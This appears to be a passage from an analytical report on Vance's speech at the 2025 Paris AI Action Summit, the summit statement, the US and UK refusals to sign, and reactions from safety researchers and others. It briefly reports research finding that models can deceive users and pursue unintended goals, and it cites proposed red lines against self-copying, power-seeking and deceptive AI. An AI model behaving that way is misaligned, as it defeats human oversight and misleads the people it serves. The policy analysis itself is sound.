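In the minute before the line, Vance talked about energy. He said AI needed reliable power and good semiconductors, yet too many of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. In the rest of the sentence, he said the future would be won by building power plants and factories to make chips. Afterwards he praised people who work with their hands and said AI would depend on "the world of atoms" more than on software. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the sentence in full. In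 Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, a copy of an Associated Press story, the quotation stops at "building", so a reader would not learn that he meant power plants and chip factories.

In the "hand-wringing" passage, Vance argued about industrial policy, claiming that countries that spend their effort on worrying will lose to countries that build. The usual reading makes that argument too broad, though it is fair about his attitude. "Hand-wringing" is a contemptuous word for worry that achieves nothing, and he had already opened by setting safety aside. But someone could agree with his claim and also want strict testing of AI models, since a government can approve a power station and inspect a model in the same year. Vance treated the two as competing but gave no example of a safety measure that had delayed a power plant or a chip factory. London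 Business School described the speech more moderately, as a warning against being "overly cautious about safety", which is closer to the text as a whole.

### Do safety rules serve the big companies?

Vance argued against safety rules partly by pointing to who asks for them. He said that those "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often companies that already led the market. When such a company requests a safety rule, he said, governments ought to ask whether the rule would benefit the public or only the company.

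The reasoning is familiar from other industries. A rule that requires tests, lawyers and paperwork may cost a start-up almost as much as it costs a large company, but the large company can easily afford it. The large company can therefore gain from a rule it also has to obey, because the rule keeps out competitors. The French commission had made much the same accusation in 2024, except that it suspected American companies of holding back foreign ones. The suspicion had some history behind it, since the heads of three leading AI companies had encouraged Sunak to hold the Bletchley summit.

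But by February 2025, the big companies were not behaving as Vance described. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also in Paris, and when Sky News pressed him on regulation he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", as Adamson and Madhani reported. Google's chief executive warned from the main stage about the risk of missing out. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules in the AI Act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, Richards (2025) called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and agreed that governments should stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Lobbyists for established businesses would probably have been less pleased if safety rules mainly protected those businesses.

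None of this is conclusive. Altman was asked only about further rules in Europe, and the Chamber represents small firms as well as large ones. Companies can also say something different in private. But the evidence from Paris points against Vance's "very often". Many of the people who had pressed governments to do more had no market position to defend. They included Bengio and the trade unions and human rights groups that wrote to Sunak before Bletchley.

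Even where Vance was right about a company's motives, his conclusion would not necessarily follow, because a rule can protect the public and also benefit the company that proposed it. If rules hurt small firms, governments can exempt those firms, or apply the rules only to the few developers that can afford to train the most powerful models. Vance's wording allowed for this, since he said only that governments should ask whom a rule would benefit. That is a sensible test, but he did not apply it to any particular proposal.

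### Could precaution kill the industry?

Vance promised that the administration's action plan would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Precautionary regulation restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe, even if nobody has proved it harmful. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting this approach in favour of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new things without asking a regulator first.

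Vance's claim that excessive regulation could kill the industry is hard to dispute as worded. The disagreement is about how much regulation is excessive. Ursula von der Leyen conceded part of the point by promising to cut red tape, but she also said that AI "needs the confidence of the people". On this view, some rules help the industry, because hospitals, banks and ordinary customers will be slow to adopt systems they do not trust.

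Vance's main evidence was a forecast that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. He credited America's "open regulatory environment". Light regulation may well have helped, but the forecast doesn't show how much, because the United States also had the leading AI companies and chip designers, as well as wealthy investors. Vance also blamed Europe's energy policy for part of its difficulties. The American lead had lasted through more than a year of Biden's executive order on AI, so that amount of regulation had evidently not ended it.

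China is also an awkward case for Vance. Adamson and Madhani described a government that pushed for control of AI at home, yet DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones. This suggests that a competitive AI industry can exist alongside heavy state involvement, but it proves little about any particular safety rule, because political control is different from safety testing.

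Vance and people who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about which mistakes are permanent. Vance said that a new industrial revolution, as important as the steam engine, "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks. He treated the lost opportunity as irreversible and the harms as something governments could deal with along the way. People who worry about catastrophic risk argue that AI's benefits would still be worth having a few years late, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. Campaigners were not alone in this worry. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for the alliance's modernisation, said around the time of the summit that unless people one day found a means of controlling AI, they would "lose control of everything". Vance did not answer the argument that a catastrophe would be irreversible, which leaves his case for speed incomplete.

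### Will AI replace workers?

Vance said in Paris that AI "will never replace human beings". He thought many AI industry leaders missed the point when they talked about replacing workers. He said that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI in law, medicine and manufacturing supplemented people's work, and he expected higher wages and better benefits to follow.

Vance gave his reasons five weeks later, in a speech to technology founders on 18 March (Vance, 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*). A journalist had suggested that his Paris speech exposed a tension between the "techno-optimists" and the "populist right" in Trump's coalition, and Vance said that he belonged to both groups. His main example was the cash machine. Many people in the 1970s feared that it would put bank tellers out of work, but he said that it made them more productive, and that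 more people now work in customer service in finance than before, for better pay. He said that innovation sometimes disrupts the labour market but has tended to raise productivity and then wages.

The history is a fair answer to the claim that automation always destroys jobs, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a cash machine does a few simple tasks and leaves the rest of the job to the teller. The companies building frontier AI want systems that can do most kinds of mental work, including whatever new tasks displaced workers might move to. Whether AI affects jobs as the cash machine did depends on how quickly and widely it improves. In an interview that May, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat told Vance that he seemed to be predicting "a relatively slow pace of change", and Vance agreed. His promise to workers therefore depended on a forecast about the technology that he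 had not mentioned in Paris.

Vance did take seriously what losing a job does to people. In March he told a story about a dinner in Silicon Valley in 2016 or 2017, where he had asked a chief executive what would replace the sense of purpose people get from work. The man answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming." Vance's wife then texted him under the table that they had to leave. He told the story as a joke but also used it to argue that no amount of welfare could make up for the loss of work. This makes it more surprising that he had no plan in case his forecast was wrong. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that no country seemed to have "a thought-out plan" for AI's effects on the labour force.

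### What he rejected and what he kept

Vance rejected safety as the main subject of an international summit, precaution as a basis for law, and foreign regulation of American companies. On the same day, his government declined to sign the summit's final statement. On NPR, Shivaram (2025) contrasted Vance's message with the Biden administration's more careful approach. Vance did not mention bioweapons or faulty healthcare algorithms, both of which Kamala Harris had raised as concerns in her 2023 London speech.

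But he kept much of what other officials had been calling safety. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", to strengthen those protections with allies, and to stop adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". To keep that promise, a government has to know which capabilities are threatening and who might obtain them, which is close to what the safety institutes had begun to study. He attributed the danger to hostile states and did not mention criminals, terrorists or accidents. This was narrower than the concern about misuse at Bletchley, and it resembles what governments soon began to call AI security. He also left out loss of control, the other main subject at Bletchley.

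He also kept one demand about how AI systems should behave, saying the administration would "ensure" that American AI was free from ideological bias. He did not explain how a government could do that without setting some standard for model outputs, which would be difficult to combine with a hands-off approach. The demand suggests that he opposed particular aims of regulation more than government influence over AI.

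Some supporters noticed Vance's qualifications. In an opinion article, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) quoted Vance's remark that safety concerns did not all go out the window. Hodges thought Vance was warning the European Union, large technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party.

### The interview in Rome, May 2025

Vance acknowledged in March that there were "concerns" and "risks", but he did not describe any. He was much more specific in May, when he spoke to Douthat in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. In the recording, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he remained optimistic about the economy, though less certain than in Paris. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages, and he said of the possibility that three million of them would lose their jobs, "I certainly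 hope it doesn't mean that."

Vance's real worry was "pretty much everything non-economic". Young people were already dating less, and he feared that millions of American teenagers would talk to chatbots that did not have their interests at heart. A chatbot built to keep someone's attention has no needs of its own, so an ordinary relationship might seem disappointing by comparison. He thought AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" in this area. He also worried that people might wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where their bank accounts were no longer safe, and that AI could disrupt communications in space.

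He had also read a paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, apparently *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Douthat had described it to listeners as a prediction that some kind of "machine god" might arrive by 2027 and either create a utopia or threaten to kill everyone. Vance did not say whether he found it convincing, but he did not dismiss it as science fiction.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This is a serious problem for a country considering a pause alone, but a weaker objection to a joint agreement, which he did not discuss. His argument also assumes that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI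 race* disputes this, arguing that Americans may have fundamentally misunderstood China's priorities and that talk of a race has damaged international cooperation.

Vance was less dismissive of the risks in the interview than in the Paris speech, but he announced no change of policy. He did not propose rules for chatbots, tests for models that could break into banks, or conditions for a pause. He said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and hoped that the Church would. He was still uneasy in September 2026, when he spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

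## The Paris statement and why the US and UK did not sign

The summit's closing text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", came out on 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech. The organisers' English version has six numbered paragraphs and runs to about two pages. It is not binding, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. Most news coverage was about the two governments that refused to sign, the US and the UK. Judging their reasons requires knowing what the text said, which commentators have not always described accurately.

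### Six priorities and three projects

The statement's first two paragraphs are mostly about development. The signatories called the rapid spread of AI "a major paradigm shift" and wanted to use it to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for 2030 that United Nations members adopted in 2015. They favoured open AI models, as long as these complied with each country's rules. They also wanted a more diverse "AI ecosystem" and help for developing countries to build AI capacity. They wrote that their approach would enable AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

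The third paragraph is the longest. After a list of existing international agreements on AI, it sets out six priorities:

- widening access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for jobs and growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
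- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The statement then describes three projects. The most substantial is the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" behind the Current AI foundation, whose tasks include auditing and training. The signatories also noted that a summit had discussed energy for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory run with the International Energy Agency. Climate Action reported that the agency's head said in Paris that the observatory would launch on 10 April and collect data on AI's electricity needs around the world. On jobs, the signatories recognised a need to learn more about AI's effects and proposed a network of observatories to study them, but they did not say who would run or pay for it.

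The fourth paragraph, on who should govern AI, is the vaguest. The signatories called for a "global reflection" on questions including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They noted work in other forums but did not say which forum should do what. They were more definite about the United Nations, and reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which UN members had agreed on in 2024. The panel is separate from the group that wrote the International AI Safety Report, which the statement does not mention.

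The statement's last paragraph lists upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Thailand. The French presidency announced that day that India would host the next summit in the series, but the statement does not mention this.

### The paragraph on "Trust and Safety"

The statement uses "safety" four times and "safe" twice, and its fifth paragraph is almost entirely about safety. CSIS wrote after the summit that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents, which is fair only as a comment on emphasis.

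The statement's passage on safety is three sentences long. The signatories first said that enjoying the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". They then commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Finally, they promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", mainly false or manipulated information, and to continue working on transparency.

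The last sentence contains the paragraph's only promises and the statement's only mention of risks. Its subject is one that British officials had deliberately left out of the Bletchley programme. Online platforms also use "trust and safety" as the name for teams that deal with abuse and harmful content. The promise about information fits that meaning better than the one governments had given "AI safety" in 2023. Macron used "trust" in a similarly broad way in his closing address, calling for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for mass control, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

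The signatories commended the summits but only "noted" the commitments companies had made there. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge something without approving it. A commentary published by eTrade for all, which welcomed the move away from safety, described the word as just short of ignoring the commitments and far from endorsing them.

Before the summit, the Transformer article *Leaked* published a draft of the statement and compared it with the two earlier texts. The table shows their wording on risk side by side.

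| Text | Risks mentioned | What governments undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | Build "risk-based policies" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Frontier AI capabilities "that could pose severe risks" | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit |
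| Paris statement, February 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | "Keep addressing" these risks and continue work on transparency |

The statement's clearest omission is the thresholds, for which it gives no proposals, new date or explanation. It also leaves out the safety institutes and their network, although several of the governments that signed ran such institutes. The shortness of the text only partly excuses what it omits, because a clause about cyberattacks or biological weapons would have been no longer than the one about information. The governments mentioned safety and praised the work already done on it, but they made no new commitment on the dangers that had been the main subject at Bletchley.

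### From the leaked draft to the final text

The draft that Transformer obtained is dated 30 January, twelve days before the final version. The six priorities and the passage on trust and safety are word for word the same in both, and the three projects barely changed. The drafters replaced "XX countries" with "over 100 countries", numbered the paragraphs and added footnotes. One footnote limits the statement to civil uses, another names the founders of the public-interest platform, and a third links the dialogue on governance to an older UN process on the information society.

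Only one sentence seems to have caused any difficulty. In the January draft of the AI Action Summit statement, the signatories took note of discussions on AI governance in other forums. In the version that officials sent to EU governments on 7 February, the signatories had instead "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final text returned to the January wording. The change hardly affects the meaning, but it shows that negotiators were still adjusting the passage on governance a few days before the summit.

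All the EU delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). This left little room for a larger rewrite, because any later major concession to the UK or the US would have meant going back to 27 governments that had just approved the text.

Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast*, published as the summit opened, reported that the Biden administration had helped draft the statement. It also quoted sources who thought the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft, so the likely American refusal was public knowledge the day before Vance spoke.

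### Who signed, and how many

News reports gave the number of signatories as 58, 60 or 61, and occasionally other figures, mostly because they counted different things. The list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French version of the statement, has 60 entries: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same 60 names in English. Figueiredo and Hersey reported 58 countries "plus the EU and the African Union" in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (2025). *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, a news agency story in the Jersey Evening Post, gives 57 countries because it lists the Vatican separately, but its total is also 60.

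The figure of 61 is harder to explain. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025), citing the BBC, gave it as the total the day after the summit. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two unions, for 63 signatories. These higher numbers may include late additions, since the French presidency said on 11 February that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). They may also be miscounts, since neither list the French presidency issued that day supports them.

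The presidency's lists of signatories differ. The English one in the AI Action Summit document has 73 numbered entries. It includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 different states. It also includes organisations, such as the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer group. Agence Europe, which reported "around a hundred countries", seems to have confused the countries that attended with those that signed.

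All 27 EU members signed, along with India, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and South Korea. China also signed, "to the surprise of some observers" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). It had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, but the Paris text probably committed it to less. The text contained no thresholds for dangerous models and plenty about the UN, open models and help for developing countries.

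According to a commentary published by RUSI, several countries involved in the Bletchley process, besides Britain and the United States, refused to sign. Saudi Arabia sent representatives to Bletchley and is on neither French list, but its absence from the lists does not by itself show that it refused.

### What Washington objected to

The United States gave no official reason for not signing, Agence Europe noted at the time, so what is known about its objections comes from other people.

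The most direct account comes from an official of a signatory country who was present for the negotiations and told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism, meaning governance through international bodies, had put the Americans off. The report, reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, gave the priority on international cooperation as an example. CSIS gave a longer list, also at second hand: the focus on multilateralism, and references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* mentioned earlier reports that phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI" had made American officials uneasy.

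These accounts fit both the statement's text and the new administration's views. The title includes the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and the fourth paragraph relies on UN bodies and includes gender equality. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called for AI free from "engineered social agendas". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, an analyst at the French research institute Ifri, thought the refusal was unsurprising because the statement's vocabulary did not reflect the administration's priorities.

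However, some of the statement's vocabulary meant less than it might have suggested to an American official. The passage on the "diversity of the AI ecosystem" is about openness and the gap between rich and poor countries, not hiring policies. The final statement left out climate, as eTrade for all pointed out, though press summaries sometimes describe the environmental objection as one about climate. The environmental passages are mainly about energy use and were partly meant to encourage investment. If the reports are right, the administration objected to the politics associated with these words in Washington at least as much as to anything the signatories had agreed to do.

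Hallam presented Vance's speech as an account of several American reservations, and academics quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* also used it to explain the refusal to sign. The speech is a reasonable guide to the administration's mood, but it does not fit the statement well. Vance attacked binding European laws, whereas the statement contains no rules for companies. He also called for international regimes that help AI to develop, and much of the statement is about that.

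### What London said, and what it may have wanted

A British government spokesman said on 11 February that the UK had not signed because, although it agreed with much of the declaration, it felt that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", City AM reported. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated this wording in a written answer on 26 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twycross (2025), another minister, used the same wording in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

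Both complaints are accurate. The paragraph on governance states that many international bodies deal with AI and that their work should not overlap, but not what any of them will do. The text does not mention national security, cyberattacks or weapons. Its limit to civil uses does not justify leaving these out, because the Bletchley Declaration covered AI's risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology even though that summit was also confined to civil AI. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had also said, as quoted by RUSI, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a possibility the final text does not mention.

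Britain also had a reputation to protect. After Bletchley, the government told the UK Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The eTrade for all commentary interpreted both the refusal to sign and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's absence as signs of British unease that later hosts had sidelined safety.

Governments often sign non-binding statements that they find vague, particularly when they agree with most of the content and the host is a close ally. The Financial Times noted that the US and UK had signed similar declarations at the earlier summits. De Roucy-Rochegonde found the British decision more surprising than the American one because the Bletchley text had gone "roughly in the same direction".

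British explanations were not entirely consistent either. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of complaining that it lacked substance. The statement contained no rules, so it is unclear what it would have restricted. Downing Street said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). In a House of Lords debate on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" but did not give any in the chamber.

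The rival explanation is that Britain did not want to be seen disagreeing with the United States. Figueiredo and Hersey reported this speculation on the day itself. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign a text like the draft, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". He was giving advice, not describing government policy, but people who knew British AI policy evidently saw the two decisions as connected. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) later argued that Britain had moved away from AI safety to match the new American priorities, and that the refusal in Paris made this visible.

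The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that Britain was following the United States. On Monday 10 February, after the American objections had become public, Kyle told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and "engaging fully with the French", and called the United States an "unignorable force". On Tuesday neither country was on the list of signatories. The prime minister's spokesman then told journalists that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That may have been true in the sense that the United States had given no formal explanation, but its objections had been in the press for at least a day. The next morning another minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was simply following the United States and said that the government made decisions "based on what's best for the British people" (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 2025). His answer does not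 settle much, because good relations with Washington could easily be part of what is best for the British people.

Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told MPs in March that the UK had joined other agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce, according to Parallel Parliament. She did not name the documents. The Trump administration reportedly objected to sustainability as a subject, so if the UK joined an agreement on it, it probably had other reasons for refusing the leaders' statement besides pleasing the Americans. But these agreements attracted far less attention than the leaders' statement, so signing them carried less diplomatic risk.

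The Oxford academics suggested that Britain declined to sign partly to align with the United States and partly because it already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Starmer had said in January that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. The academics' account is the most plausible, although it too is inferred from outside the government. The government had real objections to the text, but on their own they seem too mild to explain why it didn't sign a non-binding statement at a friendly country's summit. If the Americans had signed, Britain probably would have as well. No published document or named official confirms that, and Downing Street has consistently denied it.

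### Was there too much safety in the text?

Neither the US nor the UK said it refused to sign because the statement was too cautious about AI, though Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" on the same day. Britain officially complained that the text did too little about security. The American objections, as far as they have been reported, were mainly about international governance, inclusion and the environment. A government could also refuse to sign because it wanted more on safety, as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries to do.

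According to RUSI, the Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If this is correct, Washington did want one part of the safety agenda kept out. But the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, already omitted existential risk. The French organisers may have left it out by choice, as Bouverot's "science fiction" remark suggests, or they may have conceded the point early. The text the Americans refused to sign did not mention existential risk, but it still mentioned the environment and the United Nations.

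## How safety researchers and others reacted

When a draft of the Paris statement leaked before the signing, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading researcher on AI risk, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. Most of the published reactions to the summit were also critical, and people with very different concerns called it a missed opportunity. Some had wanted governments to prepare for the dangers of future systems, while others had wanted them to restrain the companies already selling AI. A smaller number thought governments were right to shift their focus away from safety.

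### What safety researchers wanted from the summit

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, published its requests to the hosts four days before the summit opened. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) had a covering letter from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre. The institute asked for a session on how likely loss of control was and what might prevent it, a live demonstration of a dangerous AI capability, and a joint test of one advanced model by two national safety institutes. It wanted companies to submit their Seoul frameworks well in advance so that outsiders could examine them. It also wanted "red lines" for AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

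France could not have set the red lines alone, and the new American government would probably have resisted them. But France controlled the programme and could have scheduled the session and the demonstration without asking any other government to sign anything. The complaint about the programme is therefore harder to answer than the complaint about the statement.

In an interview before the summit, published by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Russell asked for much more: "cast-iron guarantees" that AI systems would not cause mass harm to people. He was also a leader of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which ended its first conference in Paris that week with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The guarantees he wanted would require developers to show that a system is safe, and the International AI Safety Report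 had just described the available methods as immature. By Russell's standard, the governments at Bletchley and Seoul had not done enough either. A year later, at the next summit in New Delhi, he accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting companies gamble with everyone's lives, according to Fortune (2026).

Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the report, was more measured. He credited the summit with important discussions about health and the environment, but said that the benefits in those areas would come only if leaders also dealt realistically with the risks of frontier models. According to Axios, he wrote that the science pointed to major risks in the near future, that leaders needed to take them "much more seriously", and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". According to Knott, speakers at a workshop on the national safety institutes thought that the summit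 should have given the report more attention and had companies present their safety procedures for others to criticise.

Tegmark said that the statement "completely ignores" a scientific and political consensus about smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley. This overstates the consensus, because the Bletchley Declaration did not discuss machines more intelligent than people, and the scientists who wrote the later report were divided about loss of control. Tegmark made a stronger argument when he told the columnist Parmy Olson that the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns in that report. Olson wanted a deadline for binding international law and compulsory safety tests before companies release new systems.

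### How much time was left?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI systems would "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030, amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, might arrive within five years.

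These dates matter because the summits took place only about once a year. If Amodei was right, governments might have one or two more meetings before such systems existed, and France had used the Paris one to attract investment. Little was lost if AGI was decades away. As some evidence of the pace of progress, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a youth-led campaign group, pointed out that the International AI Safety Report was finished in December 2024 and already needed notes about important new advances when it came out in January.

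Even a moderate chance that Amodei's dates were right would justify some preparation by governments, just as a city prepares for a flood it does not expect in any particular year. His dates were open to doubt because developers have a commercial incentive to say that their technology will soon be extraordinarily powerful, and the safety report's experts were much less certain about the pace.

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei cited the safety report and his company's research, which had found that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals even after training that seemed harmless. He wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI, including through outside evaluators. He also wanted them to track AI's effects on jobs. But his first demand was that democracies stay ahead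 of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and Vance had said something similar from the main stage.

Tegmark was also disappointed by the summit, but he disagreed with that part. At Russell's conference he called the contest between the United States and China to build AGI a "suicide race", because nobody knew how to control the result. According to Knott's notes, he argued that more limited "tool AI" could give people the useful things they wanted, such as better healthcare, and that both countries had a selfish interest in regulating against AGI at home before making an agreement with each other.

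Hassabis barely criticised the summit. He called its discussions "really useful" and said that such events helped people to embrace AI's opportunities while reducing the risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, read this as a very polite expression of alarm, but that reading depends on what Hassabis left out. His clearest request, made on the Sunday before the opening, was for economists, philosophers and social scientists to spend more time on what people want a world with AGI to be like. Transformer noted that the summit included no such discussion.

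Other executives were happy with the new mood. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Axios that the world needed to adopt the technology faster. Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed a "very different energy" from the earlier summits. His colleagues said that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting large data centres built than in safety.

### Why some safety advocates opposed signing

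According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious. When the United States and Britain refused to sign, several people who worried about catastrophic risk were pleased. Wildeford wrote that he was glad because the text was full of platitudes and ignored the risks of misuse and loss of control that France had acknowledged at Bletchley. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, had argued before the summit that the United States should reject a text that did not address biological weapons and loss of control. Afterwards he said he was "proud" of both governments.

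Signing a weak statement does harm if later negotiators treat it as the starting point. They might take sixty signatures on a text without thresholds, or any mention of weapons, as a sign that governments had considered those subjects and decided to leave them out. Refusing to sign keeps those subjects open, but only if people understand why a government refused, and most people heard about the American refusal alongside Vance's speech.

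Connor Axiotes, a safety advocate whose comments Mowshowitz collected, did not know how happy to be about the British and American refusals to sign, since neither government seemed to have refused in order to take a stand for safety. Mowshowitz thought that only Britain had given the right reason. He believed that the American delegation had demanded that mentions of existential risk be removed from the text, then rejected the text anyway because of its language about inclusion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought that Britain was simply trying not to annoy the Americans.

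In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies quotes Tegmark's claim that the statement's weakness "led countries not to sign". That fits the reason Britain gave but not the reported American objections, which were about subjects the text did include. Writing for RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet hoped that Britain's refusal showed a willingness to defend the legacy of the Bletchley summit, and imagined Britain and the EU forming an "AI risk management bloc". They based their hope partly on Britain's continued spending on its AI institute, which is better evidence of that willingness than the refusal to sign.

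Other critics thought refusing was a mistake. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) argued that Britain risked its reputation as a leader on trustworthy AI. The fact-checking charity was mainly concerned about AI-generated misinformation, the one risk the signatories had promised to keep addressing, so it had more to gain from the text than the Future of Life Institute did. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for a Brussels think tank, Torchio (2025) saw the refusals as a sign of a "troubling crisis of multilateralism", but she still thought the summits were the best hope for international coordination on safety. Some European officials, however, told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

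### Those who welcomed the change

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, also wanted the United States and Britain to sign. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he thought their signatures would have "cemented the marginalization" of speculative risks, which was the same reason the Future of Life Institute opposed their signing. Tegmark had complained that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined" in Paris, and MacCarthy's title reuses the word to welcome that outcome.

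In MacCarthy's account, the letters of 2023 left politicians embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. They adopted the flexible phrase "AI safety", which let them work on national security, cyberattacks and disinformation while satisfying the people who feared extinction. But the phrase still suggested runaway machines. MacCarthy considered those fears far-fetched and a distraction from three dangers that he thought developers had to manage in the models themselves: help for amateurs who want to make chemical or biological weapons, large-scale disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack.

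He praised the British and American institutes for testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, and wanted such testing to continue under whatever name. He also wanted the institutes to assess algorithmic bias, because he feared governments might drop it along with existential risk.

Three Oxford academics, John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green, also liked the Paris statement, but they wanted a longer list of social dangers, whereas MacCarthy wanted a shorter list of technical ones. In the University of Oxford commentary, they called the statement a "welcome shift" from talk of existential threats towards human rights, sustainability, inclusion and work. They argued that AI would benefit workers only if governments had suitable competition policy, labour protections and incentives, and that these issues did not belong under the heading of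 safety. They did not think the summit had succeeded, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation and American pressure was pulling Europe away from its own.

Supporters of deregulation were more enthusiastic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding" and said that groups opposed to innovation had used them to try to slow or pause AI development. Some campaigners wanted a pause, but governments at Bletchley never adopted one. Thierer worried more that if rules weakened Western companies, authoritarian states would take over their markets.

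Richards, of the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted regulators to rely mainly on existing laws. He also pointed to the AI laws that states such as Colorado and California were considering, and asked Congress for one national strategy focused on opportunity. MacCarthy and the Chamber both approved of less talk about extinction, but MacCarthy expected it to make room for government testing, while the Chamber expected it to help prevent new rules.

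### Critics concerned with present harms

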